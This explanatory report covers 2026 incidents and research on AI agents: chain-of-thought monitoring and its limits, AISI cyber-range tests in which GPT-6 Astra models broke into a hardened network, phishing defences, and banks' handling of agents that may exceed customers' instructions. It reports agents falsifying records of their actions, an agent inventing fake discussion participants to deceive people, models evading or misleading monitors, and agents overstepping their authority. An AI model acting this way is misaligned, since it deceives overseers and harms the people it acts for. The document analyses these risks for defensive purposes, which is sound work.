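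The Hugging Face incident gives the optimists some support. The agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did not seem inclined to alter their reasoning, even though a grader with full access could have read it. This left investigators plain evidence of the agents' intentions. Agents that expected a human to read their reasoning might be more careful.

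Pessimists worry that this openness is an accident of how developers build and train current models. Korbak lists four ways it could end. The reasoning could drift away from ordinary English. Developers could train on the reasoning, teaching models to write reasoning that satisfies a monitor. Training aimed at something else could indirectly have the same effect. Or a new design could let models do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that never become words.

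Developers don't always manage to avoid these pressures. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. But it found that several configuration errors had caused such training in a fraction of its runs, and it has since added technical protections. It also modified its live monitor for use in reinforcement learning so that training would not encourage models to evade it.

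There are also signs that monitoring is becoming less reliable for newer models. *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz's commentary on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, summarises part of the essay's message as "our monitoring technology is starting to fail". It also describes GPT-6 Astra as lacking monitorability and calls the situation alarming, though it adds that leaked details of changes to the model's design had briefly made things look worse than they were. This is a critic's reading and not a measurement, but Pachocki has commercial reasons to play the problem down. OpenAI's reassuring results on earlier models may not apply to Astra.

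Reasoning can also be readable but misleading. In one case, Anthropic's offline monitor did better without Mythos 5's reasoning. It flagged about 1% of actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, actions and results.

The case of Anthropic's internal research model, however, supports reading a model's reasoning. The offline monitor flagged that run, but probably would have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it, because the actions alone didn't make clear that anyone had been hurt. A developer that stopped reading the reasoning would therefore fix one failure but probably miss harms like this one.

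A sensible response would be to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents Anthropic tested, according to its figures, but it would cost more and probably produce more false alarms. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity could add a check that doesn't depend on what a model writes, but the company's announcement doesn't include their detection rates.

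## Are ordinary cyber defences enough against agents that probe networks?

When an agent attacks a system, the system's owner can't read the agent's reasoning and had no say in its training, so the owner has to rely on ordinary network security. This worked fairly well in the 2026 incidents, where a software registry and a few alert people stopped harmful acts sooner than the developers did. But OpenAI's newest models are much better at hacking than the agents in those incidents.

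### What network defence does

A small manufacturer might have a website, a payroll system and computer-controlled machines. Its security staff, if it has any, would keep payroll and the machines off the public internet and restrict access, so that the freelancer who updates the website can't open payroll records. They would install patches, the fixes that software makers publish for known flaws, and watch for signs of intruders, such as an account copying payroll files at three in the morning. They would limit damage by dividing the network into separate parts and disconnecting infected machines. If all that failed, they would restore service from backups that the attacker couldn't reach.

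Reducing exposure, restricting access and patching keep attackers out. Detection, isolation and recovery matter once an attacker has got in, and they depend much more on people reacting quickly. Researchers have tested agents extensively against preventive measures but have far less evidence of how agents fare against a security team that responds.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent must work through on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company in which AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI then built harder ranges, and announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had completed the hardest.

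Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on individual computers. AISI did not plant a way in, and it gave the agents no guidance beyond telling them to gain administrative control of the research area.

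| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. It would be fairer to compare the run's length with the time a skilled human team needs. Some coverage compared it with the five months, which, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, is comparing the time to pass a test with the time to build one.

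The models' methods are more worrying than their speed. AISI found that both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Patching protects a company against flaws that somebody has already found and fixed, so it is much less useful against an attacker that can find new ones.

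### The 69.3% figure

A study published in June found that agents succeeded in up to 69.3% of attempts to break into test servers, while the worst model succeeded in 10.7%. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that the researchers tested 19 models on 300 servers, each running one vulnerable service beside either one or three secure ones. The agents had general hacking tools but no information about the target, so they had to work out which service was weak and how to exploit it.

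Every server was deliberately given a flaw, so the 69.3% measures how often the best agent exploited a weakness that was certainly there, not the chance that an agent will break into a company picked at random. The 10.7% is still a concern, because even a weak agent with that success rate would get into about 107 of every thousand such servers, and agents are cheap enough to run against a thousand.

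Results on practice targets can also overstate an agent's skill. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of hacking agents on three well-known practice machines, warns that public walkthroughs of those machines may be in the models' training data, so an agent may succeed from memory. This concern applies much less to Zero Energy, because AISI had never used the range before and the agents had no internet access.

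### How test networks differ from defended ones

Zero Energy had automatic protection running but no security team, and no person or AI investigated or responded to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. All of this probably helped the agents. The test network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. That gave the agents fewer ways in but less to search, so the net effect of these differences is unclear.

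The mistake in the set-up makes the test a poor guide to whether Astra could break into a company from outside. It may be a better guide to what a company's own agent could do, since that agent starts inside the network. The parallel is imperfect because AISI's agents had no login credentials, which a deployed agent often has, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

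In tests reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates frontier models, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks but hardly any better at evading detection. Astra's average success was 100% on tasks that simulate network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, against 51% for Sol. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The lack of successful attacks on those targets seems to conflict with AISI's result, though the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

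Real security teams also vary widely in how well they detect and respond to attacks. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked two consenting organisations, a government services body and a water and wastewater operator. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), one security team caught the first malicious file and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other organisation, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The testers read that security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

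The testers eventually took control of both networks, so a quick response to the first intrusion was not enough to keep them out. Two organisations are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the exercise involved no AI agents. But the result is a reason not to assume that the missing security team would have protected Zero Energy.

### Do the basics still decide who gets in?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks ordinary defences are enough. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that the controls that stop a human attacker also stop an agent, because both use the same techniques. His evidence is Anthropic's first three incidents, in which Claude got in through weak passwords, reused credentials and services that required no login, without needing any previously unknown flaw.

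After its own incident, AISI also concluded that standard cyber hygiene is the most effective response. But it acknowledged that its near misses had depended on alert people, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Sophos sells the defences that McKerchar recommends, but the NCSC sees much the same pattern in real attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC believes that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The attackers' tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. These attacks are deliberate crimes rather than overreach by an agent, but they face the same defences.

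This evidence doesn't show what the same attackers would do at a company that had fixed its weak passwords. Attackers usually take the easiest way in, so investigators will find weak passwords behind most break-ins for as long as weak passwords are common. The NCSC also notes that attackers are relying on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so its findings may describe attackers with weaker models than the ones AISI tested. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that the ability to find flaws will spread beyond a single model or company.

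OpenAI makes the opposing case in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. It thinks organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that an attacker will run out of time and attention. Agents can work on many approaches at once, share what they learn, and combine weaknesses that look minor when a security team assesses them one at a time. One wrong setting in an otherwise perfect network may be enough for an attack to succeed. A network that passes inspection may also become vulnerable within weeks, because staff keep changing it and some changes open gaps by accident.

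OpenAI has a reason to favour this account. Its agents exploited both unknown flaws and a shared password, and an attack through unknown flaws is less embarrassing. But AISI's results independently support the account. AISI followed many standard defensive practices when it built Zero Energy, and both Astra models still got through its defences in every run they finished.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since both expect individual controls to fail. OpenAI accepts that groups of agents don't fundamentally change how intrusions work, and it calls least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "as vital as ever". McKerchar wants companies to rehearse responding at machine speed, which would be unnecessary if preventive measures were enough.

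There is disagreement over whether basic defences, done well, are enough. They probably are against most attacks seen so far. Zero Energy is good evidence that standard preventive measures can fail against the best agents when nobody is watching. Nobody has shown how much a competent security team would change that result, which is the most useful thing the next round of tests could measure.

### Official warnings and advice

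On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, which belong to Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning to business leaders. They expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked organisations to:

- cut unnecessary access and connections to the outside
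- install security updates faster
- deal with systems that their makers no longer support
- limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication
- rehearse their response to a break-in

The agencies acknowledge that none of this is new, but it is now more urgent and they want more proof from company boards. They say leaders must not only have controls but also be confident that those controls will work in a real incident. New Zealand's NCSC more bluntly tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in.

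Britain's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI announced it, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the practical advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. AISI encourages all organisations to sign up to the NCSC's free Early Warning service and to require Cyber Essentials, a British certificate of basic security, throughout their supply chains.

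Reducing exposure is probably the most durable part of this advice, because it also helps against undiscovered flaws. Even a very capable outside agent can't directly attack a payroll system that has no internet connection. Reducing exposure does less to restrain a company's own agent, which is already inside the network, so the company has to rely on least privilege and internal barriers instead.

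### Finding flaws and fixing them

Few organisations come close to patching within hours. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which summarises the telecoms company Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches. CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to be using, which ought to be the most urgent to repair. Organisations in the study had completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%.

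In 43 days, GPT-6.2 Astra could complete 67 attacks of the median length on Zero Energy, one after another, for about $11,000. Even a company that took only 24 hours to install each fix would be slower than the median attack. The comparison is crude, because attacking a whole network is a different task from looking for one flaw, and real targets may take longer to attack. Verizon's data also ends in October 2025, before the recent surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws. But these problems are unlikely to close such a wide gap.

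Patching has slowed mainly because there are more flaws to fix. *Security Stagflation*, an analysis from the Center for Internet Security, cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. It also describes a backlog so large that some programmes that pay people to report flaws have closed, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

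AI is increasing the number of security fixes to install. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. This helps in the long run because each repaired flaw is one fewer for an agent to find, but it means more work in the short run for the people who install the updates. They have to check that an update won't break anything, and often have to stop a system to install it.

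When that article appeared in early November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true if attackers are using AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses faster, which is what the NCSC describes.

Some systems can't be patched because the maker has stopped publishing fixes. Others are hard to patch because they control industrial equipment that operators can rarely stop. The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities" and also warn about operational systems with long update cycles. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", in which companies kept outdated systems running to save money. The owner of such a system can replace it or cut it off from the rest of the network. Replacement may take years,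 so isolation is often the only quick option.

Evidence that agents could attack industrial equipment is still limited. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Both are reasons to prepare, but they don't show how well a particular power station or waterworks would withstand an attack.

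### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, credits Mythos with finding thousands of serious ones. The British government has tried this on its own networks in Project DROMOS, which officials planned as a four-week pilot and then extended to live systems. It found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The published account doesn't give the number that staff confirmed or repaired, which matters more to anyone relying on the networks. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has also used its own models to search its critical systems for flaws. It recommends that companies have agents attack their networks continuously, to find accidental gaps before somebody else does.

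The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the network, can change it and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour on it. Defenders do have this advantage, but they have to use it. The CISA testers were inside a network whose owner had every right to monitor it but didn't notice them.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more pessimistic about the near future. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his argument. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which automated systems need in order to improve. A defending agent often gets none, since a quiet week may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to the defender. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defensive agent that blocks the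 wrong connection can shut down the business it is meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each risky action, so the defence loses much of the speed of automation.

Chismon's argument applies much more to some defensive uses than to others. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. A false report of a flaw wastes an engineer's afternoon, but a mistaken automatic response might cut a hospital off from its records. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and judging each further step partly by how far its effects reach and whether staff can reverse them. He doesn't think organisations can rely on autonomous defence yet.

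Defenders also differ in how much they can spend. Britain has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents. A small company can't match that, although it may be able to afford the search itself. Computing for a median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which is small compared with the cost of staff to check the results, repair the flaws and keep the business running meanwhile.

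Access may be a bigger obstacle than price. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", and Thesis9 reports that only approved security users can have the version with fewer restrictions. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but the manufacturer with the website and payroll system will probably depend on its software suppliers and security contractors to use such models on its behalf. They can repair the products they still support, but the manufacturer has to find out for itself which of its machines are too old for that and disconnect them.

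## Can people and banks recognise a deceptive or unauthorised agent?

Cutting a network off from the internet doesn't help much if an employee lets an agent in or a customer gives it a password. In AISI's July tests, a maintainer kept one agent's harmful code out of an open-source project by reading and rejecting it. Few organisations can count on everybody to be that careful. Banks have a harder problem, because they often see only a correct password and a valid payment instruction.

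### How well people spot AI-written messages

People seem to find phishing emails less suspicious when AI has written them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a user study in which one group rated 35 emails written by language models and another rated real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The first group was less suspicious, even though its members had a moderate knowledge of phishing.

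The group that read the AI-written emails scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing than the other group (0.51 against 0.58), which may explain part of the difference. The collected emails were also not written for the people who rated them, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of AI authorship. Finally, the study measured how people rated emails, not whether they clicked on links. People asked to judge an email are already on guard, so they may do worse in the middle of a working day.

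How many people click on a phishing email depends heavily on the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises earlier field experiments, including one from 2017 in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent eight versions of an imitation phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but one version got 37.3%. Although people wrote those emails well before today's models existed, the spread is a reason to distrust any single figure for how likely a workforce is to fall for phishing, since a low click rate may only mean that the test message was unconvincing.

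### How much staff training helps

Evidence conflicts on how well training works. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a workforce through a year of simulated phishing emails, with immediate feedback for anyone who fell for one. Susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months, but at least 35.5% of employees were fooled at least once during the year. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attempts, which made them roughly three times as likely to be fooled as longer-serving colleagues.

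A much larger experiment found that phishing training had almost no benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation, randomly assigning them to different kinds of training or to none. Trained employees' failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees'. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference, and most people spent very little time on the training material.

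The hospital result deserves more weight because Ho and colleagues compared trained and untrained people during the same months, so holidays and news stories affected both groups alike. The 52% is a fall over time, and other things changed too. In the summer, for example, about a quarter of employees were on leave in any given week and many emails went unread. That study's researchers acknowledge that their design reduced such confounding factors but did not eliminate them. The organisations and the training also differed, and good training in a small company may well do more than a web page that a busy nurse closes at once.

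Even the optimistic figure leaves an attacker with good odds. Suppose a message goes to n employees, each has an independent probability p of falling for it, and one success is enough. The attacker's chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 employees each independently have a 10% chance of falling for a deceptive message, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. Training that cuts each person's chance by 52%, to 4.8%, lowers the overall chance only to about 91%. Training is much more valuable when the attacker needs one particular person to make a mistake, or when employees who recognise the message report it quickly enough to protect the rest.

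### Controls that work on a person who has been fooled

Some controls protect people even when they believe a deceptive message. The clearest example is phishing-resistant sign-in, which uses a passkey or a small hardware key. The user's device holds a secret tied to the genuine website's address. At each sign-in, the site sends a fresh random challenge, which the device signs only if the address matches. The device therefore won't sign for a fake site, however convincing the page looks, and the user has no password to reveal.

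This safeguard works well against agents that deceive people, because more convincing writing doesn't weaken it. A perfect imitation of a colleague's email doesn't help a model get past a device that never reads the email, while people find it harder to spot a fake as the imitation improves.

A secure sign-in doesn't stop an employee who has logged in properly from being tricked by a false message into making a payment. Checking with a second person or through a second channel can help. For example, an accounts clerk who receives an emailed request to change a supplier's bank details might have to ring the supplier on a number already in the company's files before the change takes effect. This protects the company even if the clerk believes the email.

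The second check has to be independent, though. A manager who approves the change after reading the same email adds very little. Several people in the same online discussion don't provide independent confirmation either, since one agent can invent them all, as the one in AISI's tests did. Confirmation also has to be rare enough for people to take it seriously. Users of Anthropic's programming tool approve nearly all its permission requests, and if a company requires a phone call for every small invoice, staff will probably stop making the calls properly. The second check is better reserved for actions that are hard to undo, such as a first payment to a new account.

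### What banks have seen

Banks also rely on staff judgement, for instance when a call-centre worker decides whether a caller is the customer. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 22 October 2026, suggested that agents were testing both the staff and the software. Unnamed sources told Mills that major American banks were detecting unauthorised outside agents in customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a login, which most banks' rules forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to take actions the user hadn't asked for.

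Charles Schwab, a large American broker, blocks AI agents that it recognises from client accounts, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets a daily report on them. In Cohen (2026), *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, Wurster says one particular agent tries to log in 30 to 50 times a week. That is a small number for a large broker, but it excludes any agents that Schwab doesn't recognise. Wurster also thinks few clients want to hand over their passwords.

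The claim that agents acted against or beyond their users' wishes is much weaker. The report names no agent, describes no transaction and gives no count or loss. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks it names, denied having seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The same sources said that many banks can't determine whether a user directed an agent's activity. Such a bank may notice an odd transfer but can't easily tell whether the customer asked for it. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* acknowledges, despite its headline, that nobody has confirmed a wave of agents emptying savings accounts.

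The word "rogue" adds to the confusion. Wurster used it for agents that try to log in on a client's behalf, which may be doing what the client wants. Morgan Stanley probably used it more narrowly in its denial. The bank could therefore be blocking outside agents, as Mills's sources say it is, without having seen one misbehave.

### Three kinds of access, one password

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $140 electricity bill. The agent might pay only the bill. It might also notice $5,000 sitting idle and move it to a savings account elsewhere, because it infers that the customer would like more interest. Or an intruder with a stolen password might send the $5,000 to their own account.

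| Who is acting | What the customer agreed to | What the bank sees | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent | This action | Correct password, valid instruction | A separate identity for the agent |
| Authorised agent that exceeds its instructions | A different action | Correct password, valid instruction | Narrow permissions, and the customer's confirmation |
| Intruder, human or AI | Nothing | Correct password, valid instruction | Phishing-resistant sign-in and fraud checks |

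A correct password shows only that whoever entered it knows it. Banks normally also look for clues such as an unfamiliar device or location, but an authorised agent may run on a cloud company's computers and look as unfamiliar as an intruder. One bank executive told Mills that it was a struggle to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer had authorised one.

Giving the agent a separate identity removes much of this confusion. The customer signs in at the bank and approves a connection for one named agent. The bank then gives that agent its own credential, which might allow it to read balances but not to pay anyone. The bank can record what the agent does and cut it off without locking out the customer. An intruder who steals the agent's credential gets only the agent's permissions. Schwab takes this approach with Anthropic's service for financial advisers, which has read-only access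 through a connection that Schwab controls.

An agent with permission to pay bills can pay the wrong one, and its credential will still look valid. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same difficulty in shopping, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Speakers at a conference held by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks might verify what a customer had delegated. A bank could ask the customer to set a payee and a maximum amount in advance, then enforce both itself. That would work for an electricity bill, but less well for "find me a good hotel", where the customer wants the agent to use some judgement.

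Banks have reason to take the middle case seriously after the 2026 incidents, even without confirmed losses, and their own agents could overstep in the same way. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent that takes an unexpected step towards its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time, and that these may compound as it keeps working inside the bank. This is an opinion article, but it fits OpenAI's experience in June, when staff misjudged an alert about the company's own agents.

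### The banks' restrictions

Several banks had barred outside agents from their accounts before the Axios report appeared. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank wouldn't let outside agents operate in customer accounts. The bank is building its own tools to protect customers and will keep agents out until those tools are ready.

Citigroup doesn't allow outside agents to log in or carry out transactions, but customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for a payment an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. In Canada, Global News'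 *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* found some large banks banning agents outright and others taking first steps to limit them.

Separating permission to read an account from permission to make payments is a sensible application of least privilege. An agent that can only read may still leak a customer's financial details, but it can't empty the account. The read-only restriction is also simple enough for a bank to enforce without judging anyone's intentions, provided that agents use the approved connection. If a customer gives an agent their ordinary password, the bank has to recognise the agent before it can apply the restriction.

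Financial companies set different limits on agents. Robinhood, an American trading app, announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. Schwab bars agents from moving money, but some of its clients trade through language models, and Wurster says that use is growing. A bad trade can lose money, as a bad transfer can, although whatever is left stays in the customer's name.

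### Objections to the restrictions

The ban may cost customers money. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an American investment firm (unconnected with Apollo Research), warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%, so an agent that moved $10,000 into an account paying 3.3% would earn its owner about $320 more a year.

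The banks would lose what those customers gain. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. American banks have brought up the movement of deposits with regulators, so the restrictions are unlikely to be purely a security measure.

A commercial motive doesn't make the banks' security argument wrong, since they can't tell the three kinds of access apart when an agent uses the customer's password. But the motive is a reason to watch what banks do once safer connections exist. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is building its own service for moving idle cash. If banks offer automatic transfers through their own software but refuse them to equally well-controlled outside agents, competition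 will look like the better explanation for the refusal.

Developers of consumer agents have their own reason to want access, since an assistant that can't pay or buy anything is less useful. They face resistance outside banking too. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal assistant, from shopping for its users.

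Both sides can cite survey evidence. PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. This is consistent with Wurster's view that few clients want to share their passwords, because heavy users are a minority and people can ask an AI about a budget without giving it a login. In the same research, consumers wanted an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase, which is close to what Bank of America proposes.

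### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

A shared password makes it hard to tell a customer's agent from an intruder, but the law treats the losses they cause differently. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, therefore describes sharing a password as a transfer of liability. A customer might recover money stolen by an intruder but not money misdirected by an agent the customer had given access.

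Regulators wrote that rule with people in mind, and how it applies to software is debatable. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that large banks have already warned customers they could be liable for agents' errors. California is now examining whether such terms are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

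The banks' position is defensible, since a customer who ignores a clear rule about passwords has created the risk. But if the customer bears the loss whenever an agent had the password, the bank has less reason to find out whether the agent followed the customer's instructions, exceeded them or had nothing to do with the transfer.

### What financial authorities said in 2026

American bank regulators have said more about the agents that banks use than about the agents their customers use. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The title is the American government's current term for AI in general, not for machines that surpass people.

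Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can send payments would therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts reports. This is a sound principle, as the false police tip from a small model suggests.

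The framework creates no binding duties, but Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set separate limits for it. Banks can therefore use the people and procedures they already have for other risks, but those procedures may be based on the assumption that a valid login represents a person's decision.

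Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general asked Congress in September to act on the threat, after federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance that year. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when something goes wrong. Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks has also warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

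The fullest treatment is *Frontier and agentic AI*, written by the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates Dubai's international financial centre, with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative. The paper is research for discussion and does not set requirements or state the regulator's policy. It examines speed, reach, authority and trust. Under "authority", it considers whether a firm controls the outcomes it intended as well as the actions it permitted. The agent that moves the idle $5,000 would fail a check on intended outcomes, but it would pass a check on permitted actions if it had general permission to make transfers.

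The DFSA also cites recent work by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, on how frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. Both are assessments of what could happen. Neither the American framework nor the Dubai paper is evidence that any bank's controls would stop an agent that exceeds its authority.

### What fraud checks, limits and reversals can contain

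Banks have dealt with stolen passwords for decades, so as well as recognising who has logged in, they use fraud checks that compare a payment with the customer's usual behaviour. These checks are best suited to catching an intruder who sends a large sum to an unfamiliar account, and less suited to catching an agent that exceeds its instructions in an ordinary-looking way, such as by booking the wrong flight or paying a real bill twice. They may also stop an authorised agent that is doing what the customer asked, because its activity is new.

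Payment limits cap losses even if the bank understands nothing about the agent. If an account has a daily limit of $500 and somebody notices the problem after two days, the loss through that route can't exceed about $1,000. But a limit on each account does little about a fault that affects many accounts together. If 10,000 customers used the same faulty agent, they could lose up to $10 million in those two days, and each payment would still look small.

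Whether a transaction can be reversed depends on its type. A customer can dispute a card purchase, and a bank may be able to recall a transfer that hasn't settled. An instant payment is much harder to recover once the recipient has moved the money on, and reversing a share trade means trading again at the current price. Delaying the first payment to a new account therefore protects customers better than promising to investigate afterwards, although it will annoy those who need to pay someone the same day.

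Even when payments can be reversed, the bank has to know which ones to reverse. Suppose an agent made 200 payments and 12 were wrong. Undoing all 200 would leave rent and wages unpaid. The DFSA uses "trusted recovery" to mean restoring critical operations with confidence in the identities, systems, data and transaction records involved, not just getting the service running again. Trusted recovery will be slow for a bank that can't separate the agent's payments from the customer's own. Mills reports that some banks are already planning what to do after a serious incident, including how to secure or restore customers' access quickly.

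### How shared suppliers could spread a failure

A bank with good controls can still suffer from a failure elsewhere. The DFSA paper warns that using a variety of direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same infrastructure, AI models and identity services. Three banks might buy fraud detection from three companies without knowing that all three products use the same underlying model. If an update made that model too lenient, all three banks would approve the same bad payments at once, and comparing their results would not reveal the problem.

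Sensible defensive actions can also together cause a larger disruption. If one bank disconnects a faulty identity service, its customers lose access for a few hours, but if every bank does so on the same morning, people across the country may be unable to pay. The DFSA's Cambridge partner points out that no firm or country can fully assess such effects alone.

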